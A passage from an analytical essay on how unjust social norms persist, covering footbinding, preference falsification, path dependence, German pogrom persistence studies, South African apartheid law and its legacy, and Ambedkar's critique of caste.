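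A convention of natural feet sustains itself the same way footbinding did. Once husbands stop expecting bound feet, no family gains by binding. Gates notes that footbinding disappeared permanently, while other customs concerning women changed unevenly. Good norms do have one advantage, because people need only coordinate to escape a convention that harms nearly everyone, and afterwards nobody has a reason to organise a return to it.

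That advantage shrinks when some people gain from the bad convention. Mackie thinks footbinding began at the imperial court to control the emperor's many consorts, and an emperor would have lost by giving it up. It became vulnerable to reform because ordinary husbands gained nothing comparable from it. By contrast, landlords who live off forced labour have no reason to sign a pledge to end it, however many of their neighbours do.

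### Hidden dissent

People can also sustain a norm that most of them privately reject. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 70 female and 40 male university students in Somalia, in which 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish female genital mutilation. Yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters.

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that each person who keeps quiet makes support for the norm look closer to unanimous, which gives the next person more reason to keep quiet. Over time, people may forget the objections, since they rarely think of arguments they never hear.

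Kuran also explains why such norms sometimes collapse without warning. In an example of the kind he uses, ten people dislike a rule, and each will criticise it only after a certain number of others have. One is willing to go first, two need two others, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. The first person speaks up and nobody joins. Now suppose one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. That person joins the first, their criticism brings in the person who still needs two, and the process continues until nine of the ten have spoken. Kuran thinks this is why the fall of the communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of their opponents.

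Silence also protects good norms. Where most people condemn racism, racists have a reason to keep their opinions to themselves, which makes the norm against racism look stronger and discourages others from challenging it. A good norm may therefore have less support than it appears to have, and could collapse as suddenly as a bad one.

### Signals from law

If people follow what they believe is the majority view, a court can strengthen a norm by changing that belief without changing anyone's own opinion. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) tested this around the time of the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. In a controlled experiment, participants who were told that a favourable ruling was likely perceived more support for same-sex marriage among other Americans than a comparison group did, and they were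 also more supportive themselves.

The researchers then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves, before and after the actual decision. Perceived support for same-sex marriage rose after the ruling, but according to the ABA Journal, personal opinions about same-sex marriage and gay people did not change. Liberals' and conservatives' perceptions shifted similarly. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, one of the researchers reports that the survey covered about five months. The immediate jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years.

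The survey is better evidence of the ruling's effect, because participants responded to a real event rather than a researcher's description of a hypothetical one. But the ruling applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and some of the shift may have come from news coverage and public celebrations. Five months may also have been too short for opinions to follow perceptions.

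Another study suggests that law can affect attitudes, though not always in the intended direction. The psychologist Eric Hehman and colleagues found that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not done so before the Supreme Court's ruling, bias had been falling but rose afterwards. Hehman suspects that people there saw the federal decision as a threat to their values. These are associations, and states that legalised early may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced bias.

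A ruling can therefore help keep a norm in place even if it persuades nobody, because people who disagree with it may conclude that they are in the minority and fall silent. This can happen whether or not the ruling is just. The Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion might have a similar effect, a possibility raised in the Behavioral Scientist article. Few Americans think that this decision and the earlier one were both right, so most should accept that a court can support a bad norm in this way. The backlash shows that some people resist the signal, but they resisted because it conflicted with what they already valued, which could happen with a good ruling or a bad one.

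### Rising costs of reversal

Once a norm is in force, people make plans around it, and those plans make it harder to remove. The political scientist Paul Pierson analyses this in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. The standard illustration is an urn containing one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red is 50% at first, rises to two-thirds if the first ball is red, and reaches 80% after three reds in a row. After hundreds of draws the proportion of red balls hardly changes, and where it settles depends largely on luck in the first few draws.

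Pierson takes the social equivalents of the added balls from the economist Brian Arthur: setting up an arrangement is expensive, people get better at using it, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people back whatever they expect to win. Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this kind of self-reinforcement because whoever wins an early contest can use public authority to change the rules in their own favour. State pensions, for example, can be costly to reverse. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so if a government switched to individual savings accounts, one generation would have to pay for both the people already retired and itself.

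Pensions are a benign case, but the process would be the same for a rule that reserved a skilled trade for one group. Members of that group would train for the trade, buy premises and borrow against their expected income, while everyone else would learn other work. After thirty years, repeal would threaten the savings of people who had never voted for the rule, and few outsiders would have the skills to enter the trade. Many people who thought the rule unjust would still have a reason to keep it.

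Legislators can also deliberately entrench a norm, which means making it harder to change than to keep. Norms can become entrenched through formal rules or through accumulated interests and habits. If a constitution requires a two-thirds majority of the legislature for amendment, just over a third of legislators can block a change to any clause, whether it protects a minority from persecution or an aristocracy from taxation.

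The colour of the balls makes no difference in the urn model, but people do care about the content of a norm, and may invest little in one they hate enough. This favours norms that benefit people with money and organisation, who can invest most and complain most effectively when they stand to lose. An unjust rule mostly harms the people it excludes, who often have no vote. A government that weighs only the harms it hears about will overestimate the harm of repealing the rule relative to the harm of keeping it.

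### Teaching

In *Another Brick in the Wall?*, Rehren and Sauer (2024) argue, partly with the help of a computer simulation, that the main effect of moral education is often to keep existing norms stable. They accept that moral education aims to improve young people's beliefs and behaviour, and that social learning drives some episodes of moral progress. But even when conditions allow education to contribute to change, they think it far from clear that the change will usually be for the better.

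A simple calculation shows how teaching can stabilise a norm. Suppose that 70% of adults hold one norm and 30% hold a better one, and that each child consults three adults at random and adopts the majority view. The chance that at least two of the three hold the common norm is 78%, so 78% of the next generation hold it, followed by 88% and 96% in the two generations after that. The better norm nearly disappears within three generations, without anyone suppressing it, because children have fewer and fewer people to learn it from. The same process would have spread the better norm if it had started at 70%.

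Content can change the outcome if children find some norms more convincing than others. Rehren and Sauer discuss this kind of "content bias" alongside prestige bias. Suppose one in ten of the children who would have learned the common norm switch to the better one because it makes more sense to them. The better norm then survives but eventually settles at about a sixth of the population. If one in five of those children switch, the better norm takes over completely.

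This calculation suggests that a weak preference for good norms may achieve little against an entrenched majority, while a somewhat stronger one could transform a society. The numbers are invented, and people can be convinced by norms that aren't right. A doctrine's content may also help it spread by flattering its believers. Still, premise 1 needs qualifying, because if children are on the whole more receptive to justice than to injustice, teaching will not pass on all norms equally well.

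### Moral feeling

Teaching is more effective when children come to see a rule as a moral one. Buchanan and Powell call a moral norm "invalid" when it treats a permissible act as wrong. Past bans on lending at interest and on sex before marriage are plausible examples. Such norms place "surplus moral constraints" on people, and Buchanan and Powell count removing them as an important kind of moral progress because it restores liberty.

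On their account, cultural evolution can produce and preserve such norms because a norm can spread without being morally justified. It might spread because it once helped a group stay together, because powerful people profit from it, or because people have false beliefs about harm. Mackie calls a particularly persistent form of the last case a belief trap. Some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. A mother who believes this will not risk her child to test it, so she does not get the evidence that would refute it.

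Moral feeling also protects a norm, because it changes how people treat someone who questions it. Someone who questions a rule of sexual purity may seem to be admitting to misconduct, while someone who questions a parking rule is only suggesting a different arrangement. Families defended footbinding and infibulation, the harshest form of female genital mutilation, as matters of honour, so critics risked their own reputations. The philosopher Charlie Blunden argues that when a practice comes to seem natural, people may not see it as open to question, and this can happen to long-lived practices.

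Moral feeling makes people slower to reconsider a rule whether or not the rule deserves reconsideration, so it also helps to preserve good norms. Most people today would rightly refuse to discuss reintroducing slavery, even if shown that it would lower food prices. People can also wrongly stop treating something as a moral matter, so removing moral feeling from a rule is not always an improvement. Some conservatives go further and argue that tampering with inherited norms is reckless because they may serve purposes nobody now understands. Buchanan and Powell reject that as a general argument against reform.

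### Medieval pogroms and interwar Germany

Expectations, silence, teaching and moral feeling can all operate without courts or officials, so a norm may not need institutions to stay in place. Voigtländer and Voth (2012) test this in *Persecution Perpetuated*. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and people in many towns murdered their Jewish neighbours. Other towns, sometimes only a few miles away, have no record of an attack. Most Jewish communities had disappeared from Germany by 1550, and Jews did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. Voigtländer and Voth compared what happened in these same towns after the First World War.

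Their main sample consists of 325 towns with Jewish communities in both periods, 235 of which had pogroms during the plague. The towns with medieval pogroms were more hostile to Jews in the twentieth century on every measure:

| | Pogrom in 1348–50 | No pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% (19 of 232) | 1.1% (1 of 88) |
| Average Nazi vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
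| Towns where attackers damaged or destroyed a synagogue in 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Voigtländer and Voth combined six such measures into one index. Towns with medieval pogroms scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If scores followed a bell curve, the average pogrom town would be more hostile than about 62% of the others. They found similar results when they compared each town with its nearest neighbours that had a different medieval history, typically about 20 miles away, so a broad regional difference is less likely to explain the pattern.

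Medieval history still explains only a small part of the variation. More than nine in ten of the towns with medieval pogroms had none in the 1920s, and the link with the Nazi vote had disappeared by 1933, when the party drew mass support everywhere. The roughly sevenfold difference in 1920s attack rates between towns with and without medieval pogroms also depends on very few events. If attacks had occurred in two more of the 88 towns without medieval pogroms, the rate in that group would have been 3.4%, and the ratio would have been less than two and a half.

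There are also doubts about this kind of research in general. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so several hundred towns provide less evidence than several hundred independent cases would, and unrelated things that both vary by region can appear connected. Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, applied basic checks for this to 25 studies of historical persistence and found that effects typically fell by more than half, leaving most of the well-known results statistically insignificant. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that the unusually strong statistical results in many such studies may reflect spurious correlation. Comparing close neighbours reduces this problem but may not remove it.

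Joseph Francis used large language models to recode the German study's historical sources and concluded that its results were fragile. In their reply, *Persistence Perpetuated* (2026), Voigtländer and Voth say that he changed roughly 8% of the codings and made many linguistic and historical mistakes. They report that the overall index remains highly significant even with his data, as do most of the individual measures when they compare neighbouring towns. If so, the general pattern holds after the recoding, although some of the individual results are less secure.

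Voigtländer and Voth found no evidence that institutions or civic organisations had kept the hostility alive, and they suspect that parents passed it on to their children. But churches displayed sculptures that degraded Jews, passion plays portrayed them as killers of God, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 pogrom every year until 1968. Churches and annual festivals are institutions, so the study is better evidence that hatred can last without legal support than that it can last without any institutions.

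Families and neighbours may have preserved antisemitic attitudes for nearly six centuries, through long periods when few of them can have met a Jew. This is awkward for Sauer's claim that individual minds are poorly suited to preserving moral attitudes. But the attitudes persisted mainly where the population was stable. Before 1820, newcomers made up only about 2% of a typical town's population per generation, and the link with the Middle Ages was much weaker in cities that grew quickly through migration. Institutions may be less vulnerable to migration, because a town's existing laws apply to newcomers whatever their parents taught them.

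The link was also close to zero in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a medieval trading network in northern Germany. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that hostility to outsiders was expensive for long-distance traders. If so, the hatred could have faded without the traders recognising it as wrong, and tolerance might fade in the same way in a town where persecution was profitable. In most places neither attitude faded completely, and towns that had spared their Jewish residents in 1349 were, on average, still less hostile in the 1920s.

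## Apartheid in South African law

Hostility to Jews apparently lasted for centuries in some German towns with little support from statutes, but in South Africa white legislators wrote racial hierarchy into law. By 1985 the country's racial laws filled more than 3,000 pages, according to *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star 1999), a study of classification systems. South Africa's constitution also contained a clause protecting the vote of some citizens who were not white, so the same legal system included both a bad norm and a better one.

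### Land law before 1948

In 1913 Parliament passed the Natives Land Act, which barred Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. Africans could still live on white-owned farms as workers, so the law gave white farmers labour as well as land. The Native Trust and Land Act of 1936 allowed the reserves to grow to about 13%. This limit remained even when black South Africans made up 80% of the population, according to The Citizen's *How white farmers still dominate land ownership in South Africa* (2026).

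The National Party won the 1948 election on a promise of apartheid, or "apartness". By then white farmers had spent 35 years buying and mortgaging land assuming that no African could bid for it. The new government kept the land laws and extended racial separation to towns, schools, jobs and marriage. To do this it needed an official record of each person's race.

### Assigning a race

Under the Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950), the Director of Census classified everyone as white, coloured or native, starting from the 1951 census returns. The Act defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, excluding anyone who looked white but was generally accepted as coloured. A native was someone who belonged, or was generally accepted as belonging, to an aboriginal race or tribe of Africa. Everyone else was coloured, a class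 the government later divided into subgroups such as Malay, Indian and Chinese.

Under these definitions, a person's legal race depended partly on what their neighbours thought. Bowker and Star suspect that legislators at first avoided a test of descent because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable African ancestry.

People could object to their own classification or to anyone else's. Someone who challenged another person's classification had to deposit ten pounds, which the state kept if the objection failed. A board of at least three people, led by a serving or former judge or magistrate, heard the case. Both sides could bring lawyers and cross-examine witnesses, and the person whose race was in dispute could appeal to the Supreme Court within thirty days.

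The hearings were humiliating. Officials ran combs through people's hair, studied their profiles and felt their earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones. In the "pencil test", a person whose hair held a pencil while they bent over could not be reclassified from black to coloured. The average wait for an appeal was fourteen months. About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. Judges were more sympathetic than the boards. A 1967 legal review found that the courts had upheld the board in only one of ten reported cases on the merits. However, going to court was slow and expensive.

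In 1966, when Sandra Laing was ten, her white boarding school expelled her and officials reclassified her from white to coloured. Her parents were white, but her skin was darker than theirs, and after some teasing at school she had tried to scrub the colour off with scouring powder. After the reclassification she could not attend any white institution, and she could legally live with her parents only if they registered her as a servant. They taught her at home and appealed as far as the Supreme Court. For a long time she still put on her uniform on school mornings and sat waiting in the house.

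In 1967 Parliament changed the law to classify children by descent if both their parents were classified as white, and officials reclassified Laing as white. But white parents still didn't want her in school with their children. By 1983 she was estranged from her family, living with a black man and applying to change her racial classification again so that the relationship would be legal.

Laing's parents had a right of appeal and eventually got the result they wanted. But the boards and courts could consider only which category she belonged in. They had no authority to ask why a child's category should determine where she went to school. An institution can therefore review its decisions at length without examining the underlying norm.

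### What followed from the category

Once a person had a race, other laws attached consequences to it.

| Law | What depended on race | End |
|---|---|---|
| Group Areas Act, 1950 | Where people could live, own property and trade | Repealed in 1991 |
| Pass laws, tightened in 1952 | Whether Africans could stay and work in a town | Repealed in 1986 |
| Reservation of Separate Amenities Act, 1953 | Which buses, beaches and waiting rooms people could use | Repealed in 1990 |
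| Bantu Education Act, 1953 | Which schools Africans attended and who controlled them | Replaced in 1979, but separate departments lasted until 1994 |
| Homeland laws, 1951–1970 | Where Africans held citizenship | Homelands reabsorbed in 1994 |

Under the Group Areas Act, the government could reserve a neighbourhood for one racial group, and everyone else had to leave. In 1966 it reserved District Six, a racially mixed part of central Cape Town, for white people, and it eventually removed about 60,000 people. The Surplus People Project, a research group that documented removals across the country, estimated in 1983 that the authorities had moved about 3.5 million people since 1960, including those evicted from farms and those sent to the homelands.

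The pass laws limited an African's stay in a town to 72 hours unless the person had a permit or qualified to stay through birth, long residence or long service with an employer. Africans over sixteen had to carry a passbook recording their jobs, taxes and permits. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws and related controls between 1916 and 1984, an average of nearly 700 a day. One man who couldn't read, called D.L. in the records, was jailed for removing pages that the printers had mistakenly left out of his passbook. The Supreme Court eventually set the conviction aside, but by then his prison record had made it impossible for him to find work.

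The Bantu Education Act transferred African schools, most of them run by missionaries, to the Department of Native Affairs. Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister responsible, told the Senate in 1954 that Africans had no place in white society above the level of certain kinds of labour. By about 1970 the state was spending more than ten times as much on each white pupil as on each African pupil.

The homeland laws were meant to remove the need to justify this inequality. Parliament assigned Africans to ethnic homelands based on the old reserves, and in 1970 it made every African a citizen of one, including those who had never been there. Four homelands became nominally independent between 1976 and 1981, and millions of people lost their South African citizenship as a result. The government could then describe Africans in the cities as foreign workers.

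Legislators could reuse the categories for new purposes. *Mind Your Colour*, a history of how South Africans have portrayed coloured people, notes that the Industrial Conciliation Act of 1956 used the same definition of "coloured" as the 1950 register. That Act let the government reserve skilled jobs by race.

The laws sometimes conflicted. A child of an Indian father and an African mother could grow up in an Indian area under the Group Areas Act, but had to leave at sixteen if their new identity card listed them as "native". Vic Wilkinson, a Cape Town jazz musician, officially changed race five times as he married and moved house.

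### Applying the hierarchy without deciding on it

Most of the people who ran this system could do their work without deciding whether white people deserved more than black people. A clerk looked up a classification, and an employer checked that a worker's passbook was in order and signed it each month. Many of them no doubt believed in white supremacy, but the work only required them to follow procedure. This supports the claim that institutions preserve norms through records and routines, whatever those norms are.

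Bowker and Star's account of school principals shows how far responsibility for apartheid could spread. At a Cape Town high school that the anthropologist Graham Watson studied in the 1960s, the principal turned away children who looked too dark, sometimes even when the family held white identity cards, and told their parents that the school was full. He worried that white parents would complain and that good teachers and pupils would go elsewhere. One principal said he could accept a particular child, but asked what he would do when the rest of the family came to a school function. Principals with these worries could enforce the racial hierarchy while blaming other people's prejudice for it.

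The officials still had plenty of discretion, and some used it kindly. The same school had admitted many children whom the local school board called "slightly coloured". Refusing someone to their face was awkward, so many officials let a doubtful case pass. When staff at one hospital could not decide on an unconscious patient's race, they put her in a side ward by herself. Such kindness helped individuals cross the line between racial categories but did not change where that line was drawn.

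### The entrenched vote

In the Cape Province, men of any race could vote if they met property or income requirements and could write. The constitution of 1909 entrenched this right. An ordinary bill needed a simple majority in each house of Parliament, but a bill to take away the Cape vote on the basis of race needed two-thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together.

The courts enforced the clause at first. In 1917 the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, held that the Natives Land Act could not apply in the Cape, because it would stop Africans from acquiring the property that qualified them to vote. Parliament then weakened the African vote without taking it from anyone. It enfranchised white women in 1930, and in 1931 it dropped the property and literacy requirements for white voters only. In 1936, with the two-thirds majority the clause required, it moved African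 voters in the Cape to a separate roll, where they could elect three white representatives.

Coloured voters remained on the common roll, and the National Party wanted to remove them as well. The conflict took five years:

1. In 1951 the government passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by simple majorities, giving coloured voters in the Cape a separate roll and four white representatives.
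2. Coloured voters sued, and in March 1952 the Appellate Division unanimously struck the Act down. The government argued that Parliament was sovereign. The judges replied that Parliament had to follow the procedure in the constitution.
3. Parliament then declared itself a "High Court of Parliament" with power to overrule the judges. The Appellate Division struck that law down too.
4. The National Party won a larger majority in 1953, but its attempts to get two-thirds of a joint sitting in 1953 and 1954 failed.
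5. In 1955 the government enlarged the court to eleven judges for constitutional cases. It also enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed the method of election so that the majority party in a province took all of that province's elected seats.
6. In February 1956 a joint sitting removed coloured voters from the common roll by 173 votes to 68. The enlarged court upheld the result later that year, with one judge dissenting.

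The National Party had won 94 of the 159 seats in the lower house in 1953. With the old Senate, it would have needed 44 of the 48 senators to reach the required 138 votes in a joint sitting. In the new Senate it held 77 of the 89 seats, which put it above the new requirement of 166 votes.

The constitution entrenched the franchise by requiring a two-thirds majority to change it, which kept coloured voters on the common roll for five more years. But changing the Senate took only a simple majority, so the government could change which members voted on the franchise. Coloured voters had little power to stop this because white voters elected nearly all the members. In 1968 Parliament abolished even the four seats in which white members represented coloured voters.

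How long entrenchment protected a clause depended on who benefited from it. The same constitution gave the same protection to the clause that made English and Dutch (later Afrikaans) equal as official languages. When the government removed the courts' power to review Acts of Parliament in 1956, it made an exception for the language clause. Most white South Africans spoke one of the two languages, and both groups had the votes to defend them.

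### Constant force and constant legislation

Apartheid did not simply preserve itself, as a convention such as footbinding did. A family that gave up footbinding on its own did worse, whereas Africans had strong reasons to break the pass laws every day. Wages were much higher in the cities than in the reserves, and even hundreds of arrests a day did not stop people from moving to the cities.

Parliament also had to keep changing the law, often overriding court rulings when it next met. Courts had held that separate public facilities must be reasonably equal, so the Separate Amenities Act declared that they need not be. David Wong, a Chinese man in Durban, received a white identity card after his neighbours swore that they accepted him as white. Parliament responded by amending the definition so that people who admitted to a particular descent would be classified accordingly. In another case,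 judges held that the government's proclamation dividing coloured people into subgroups was too vague to be valid. One of them warned the woman who had won the case that new legislation might affect her again.

The constant amendment of apartheid laws counts against a strong version of content neutrality, on which institutions preserve bad norms as easily as good ones. Laws against murder rarely need so much amendment, because most people don't want to commit murder and judges don't want to excuse it. Apartheid still lasted more than forty years because white voters, who chose the government and received most of the benefits, were willing to pay for its enforcement.

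### Why apartheid ended

By the 1970s apartheid was becoming harder to maintain. Manufacturers needed skilled workers who stayed in one place, and the white population was too small to supply them. Strikes in Durban in 1973 showed that black workers could disrupt production even without legal unions, and the government recognised black unions in 1979. Police killed hundreds of people after school pupils in Soweto rose up in 1976 against compulsory teaching in Afrikaans. A wider revolt in the townships from 1984 led the government to declare states of emergency. In 1986 it abolished the pass laws, which it could no longer enforce effectively.

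International pressure increased at about the same time. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and South Africa suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The United States imposed wider trade and investment sanctions in 1986. The economist Philip Levy argued in 1999 that the official sanctions had probably done only limited economic damage, and gave more weight to internal opposition, the inefficiency of the system and the collapse of communism. The order of events fits his view fairly well, since the revolt began before the banks pulled out and the main American sanctions were imposed. But sanctions could have worked by making white South Africans feel isolated, which is harder to measure than lost trade.

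In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released Nelson Mandela. Neither side could expect to win outright, because the government still controlled the army, and the ANC could make the country very hard to govern but could not overthrow the government. The collapse of communism had weakened the ANC's foreign backers and made it easier for the government to tell white voters that the ANC was no longer a communist threat. In March 1992 nearly 69% of white voters supported further negotiations.

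Resistance was probably the most important cause, because it made apartheid harder to enforce and alarmed the banks, but negotiation turned the stalemate into an election. The white vote in 1992 doesn't show how many people had changed their minds about racial hierarchy. Some had, while others had decided it was no longer worth keeping. Either way, the courts and the register could not preserve the norm once the people who controlled them stopped enforcing it.

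### Repeal and the new constitution

In 1991 Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act, the Group Areas Act and the land laws of 1913 and 1936. Officials stopped classifying newborn children by race. Adults kept their old classifications for some purposes until the first democratic election in 1994, because the existing constitution still provided for separate chambers elected by race.

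The 1996 Constitution bans unfair racial discrimination and lets the courts strike down statutes that violate its Bill of Rights. Amending the Bill of Rights takes two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. This supermajority rule resembles the old Cape clause, except that all adult citizens now elect the legislators who vote on amendments.

The new Bill of Rights also protects property. The state may take land for a public purpose or in the public interest, but it must pay "just and equitable" compensation, based on factors that include the land's market value and how the owner acquired it. People who lost land because of racially discriminatory laws after 19 June 1913, the date of the Natives Land Act, can claim it back or receive redress. Otherwise, existing title remained valid. A farm that a white family had bought in 1950, when no African could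 bid for it, still belonged to that family in 1997. Ordinary property law now protected what owners had gained from the racial norm, so they no longer needed the norm to keep it.

### What outlasted repeal

Large differences remain more than thirty years later. White-headed households had an average income of 676,375 rand in the Stats SA *Income & Expenditure Survey (IES) 2022/2023*, by the national statistics agency, compared with 143,632 rand for black African households:

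| Head of household | Average annual income (rand) | Share in the richest fifth, by income per person |
|---|---|---|
| White | 676,375 | 73.2% |
| Indian or Asian | 417,431 | 40.6% |
| Coloured | 260,816 | 20.5% |
| Black African | 143,632 | 13.7% |

White households therefore had about 4.7 times the income of black African households. The gap may be narrowing. Stats SA's *South African Households Spend R3 Trillion Annually* reports that real spending rose 8.8% among black African households between 2015 and 2023 and fell 20.7% among white households, but the agency warns that white households may have under-reported their spending. Although the groups rank by income in the order that apartheid's legislators intended, these figures cannot isolate the effect of apartheid law, since schooling, unemployment and economic policy after 1994 have all affected incomes.

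Urban housing has kept much of its apartheid-era pattern. In July 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled on the province's sale of a former school in Sea Point, a well-off area of Cape Town, to a private school. allAfrica's *Huge Court Victory in Battle for Affordable Housing in Cape Town* (2026) reports that the record before the court contained no evidence of completed social or affordable housing in the city centre. Thousands of workers still commute from the edge of the city before dawn. The judges unanimously held that high land prices, a legacy of apartheid, did not excuse the city and province from their duties, and gave them three months to report on their plans.

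Change has been slowest in farmland. The government originally aimed to redistribute 30% of white-owned land but has redistributed only an estimated 12% to 20%, according to *Study Explains Why South Africa's Land Reform has Stalled* (2026), a summary of research by Alex Dyzenhaus. The programme relied mainly on white owners choosing to sell. Dyzenhaus interviewed farmers on both sides and found that some white farmers had sold land to create a buffer between their own farms and neighbouring black communities. Many of the new black owners received too little support to farm profitably. Black farmers still produce only about 10% of commercial output, according to Xinhua's *South Africa to release 2.5 mln hectares of state land* (2026).

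One explanation is that the property clause blocks reform. In 2021 the ANC tried to amend it to allow expropriation without compensation, but won 204 votes when it needed 267. Parliament then passed an ordinary law, the *Expropriation Act, 2024* (Republic of South Africa, 2024), which identifies cases where paying nothing may be just and equitable. The president signed it in January 2025, but more than a year later it had not come into force, according to Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*. In August 2026 three High Court judges in Cape Town heard challenges to the Act from several organisations, including the Democratic Alliance, a member of the governing coalition (Hawker, 2026, *Unpacked*).

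Administration seems to be at least as large an obstacle. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee found that the land department had left about a quarter of its budget unspent, including more than 2.28 billion rand intended mainly for people with restitution claims. Parliament of South Africa's *Land Reform Committee to Adopts Preliminary Budgetary Review and Recommendations Report* gives the provisional figures. The department allocated 35,539 hectares against a target of 44,000 and settled 239 claims against a target of 281. In October President Cyril Ramaphosa announced that black farmers would receive title to about 2.5 million hectares of state land. At the department's recent rate of allocation, this would take about seventy years, though giving title to people who already lease state land could be faster.

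The Constitution also obliges the state to help citizens gain access to land on an equitable basis. Wits University's *Thirteen priorities for the new Equitable Access to Land Bill* (2026) points out that no national law has given effect to this duty in thirty years. The government planned to publish a bill in June 2026, but campaigners now expect it in 2027. By contrast, the Population Registration Act provided for a director, a national register and a card for every adult, and officials were using it within a few years. The land duty has a higher legal status than that Act had, but it still lacks a law specifying how officials should carry it out.

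## Caste in custom, scripture and administration

South Africa's government needed a register, a board and an identity card for every adult to maintain its racial hierarchy. Caste in India has lasted far longer, and for most of that time no central state could have kept such records. Families, priests and caste councils mostly enforced it. Governments sometimes helped them but have officially tried to stop them since 1950. *Discrimination as Focal Point* (2017) argues that discrimination by caste, race or gender can arise from the free market itself, so removing government interference does not end it.

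### Varna, jati and untouchability

The English word "caste" covers two Indian terms. The first, varna, is a scheme of four ranked classes in ancient Hindu texts. In the creation story of the *Manusmriti*, a law book traditionally ascribed to the sage Manu, the four classes came from the body of a cosmic giant. Brahmins (priests and teachers) came from the mouth, Kshatriyas (warriors and rulers) from the arms, Vaishyas (traders and farmers) from the thighs, and Shudras (artisans and labourers, who were to serve the rest) from the feet.

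A jati is the caste group that matters in daily life. People are born into a jati, marry within it and often inherit its trade. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey, 2026) reports an estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 jatis, with about twelve in an average village.

Higher castes treated the people outside the four varnas as "untouchable", believing that contact with them, or with water they had used, was polluting. Their work included tanning leather and removing human waste. Before independence they could not enter temples or draw water from common wells, and most schools turned them away. Many now call themselves Dalits, "the oppressed", and the official term is Scheduled Castes. They and the high castes each make up about a fifth of the population.

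Jatis are endogamous, meaning their members marry within the group. Many Hindus must also avoid marrying within their own gotra, a clan that claims a common ancestor.

### Ambedkar on marriage

B. R. Ambedkar, who later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, came from an untouchable caste. In 1916, as a student at Columbia University, he read a paper on the origins of caste to an anthropology seminar. The paper opens the first volume of *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches* (1979). Ambedkar argued that a class became a caste when it stopped marrying outsiders. Earlier scholars had defined caste by ideas of pollution, by occupation or by the refusal to eat with outsiders, but he thought these were side effects, since many societies had purity rules and hereditary trades without having castes.

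A closed group then has to manage its own marriages. If it has equal numbers of marriageable men and women and a husband dies, his widow might marry outside the caste, or marry inside it and leave an unmarried girl without a husband. A widower causes the same problem in reverse. Ambedkar argued that three high-caste customs dealt with this: sati, in which a widow burned on her husband's funeral pyre, a ban on widows remarrying, and the marriage of young girls, which supplied widowers with brides. In his view, these customs "were honoured because they were practised," and praise of them as wifely devotion came later.

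Ambedkar's arithmetic is weaker than he suggests, because widows could have married widowers. If ten husbands and eight wives die in a caste of a hundred couples, the ten widows and eight widowers can form eight new couples, leaving two widows without partners. Many lower castes let widows remarry and still stayed endogamous. But his broader claim has held up well. A caste whose members married freely outside it would lose its boundary within a few generations.

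Ambedkar also denied that Manu or the Brahmins had imposed caste, since nobody had the power to do that. Brahmins closed their own group, and other groups copied them because Brahmins had prestige. The castes closest to them in rank adopted all three marriage customs, while those further down adopted only some. Other groups became castes without choosing to, because every group around them refused to marry outsiders and they could marry only among themselves. People expelled from a caste often had to form a new one for the same reason.

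### Scripture and the exchange with Gandhi

In the 1916 paper Ambedkar wrote that preaching had not created the caste system and would not end it. Twenty years later he made religious belief his main target. The two positions are compatible because the first is about how caste began and the second is about why it continued. He already thought in 1916 that caste no longer needed any support except belief.

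A society of high-caste reformers in Lahore invited B. R. Ambedkar to preside over its 1936 conference, but cancelled the event after a dispute over his address. He published the text himself as *Annihilation of Caste*. He agreed with the reformers that marriage between castes was the real remedy, but saw little use in arranging such marriages while most Hindus believed that the Shastras, their sacred law books, forbade them. He argued that people observed caste because they were religious, not because they were inhuman, so reformers had to attack the authority of the Shastras.

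Ambedkar described how that authority kept criticism out. Manu told Hindus to follow scripture, tradition and established custom, and prescribed expulsion for anyone who used reason to challenge the sacred texts. Ambedkar read "custom" as any ancient custom, "good or bad". A Hindu who broke caste rules on a railway journey could do penance and resume observing them, without asking why rules that could be broken on a train should apply at home. The ranking of castes also divided opponents of the system, since almost every caste had another beneath it and would lose some status if the system ended.

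Ambedkar also rejected the philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan's appeal to the survival of Hindu civilisation for more than four thousand years. He replied that survival alone does not show whether a community has lived in honour or in captivity.

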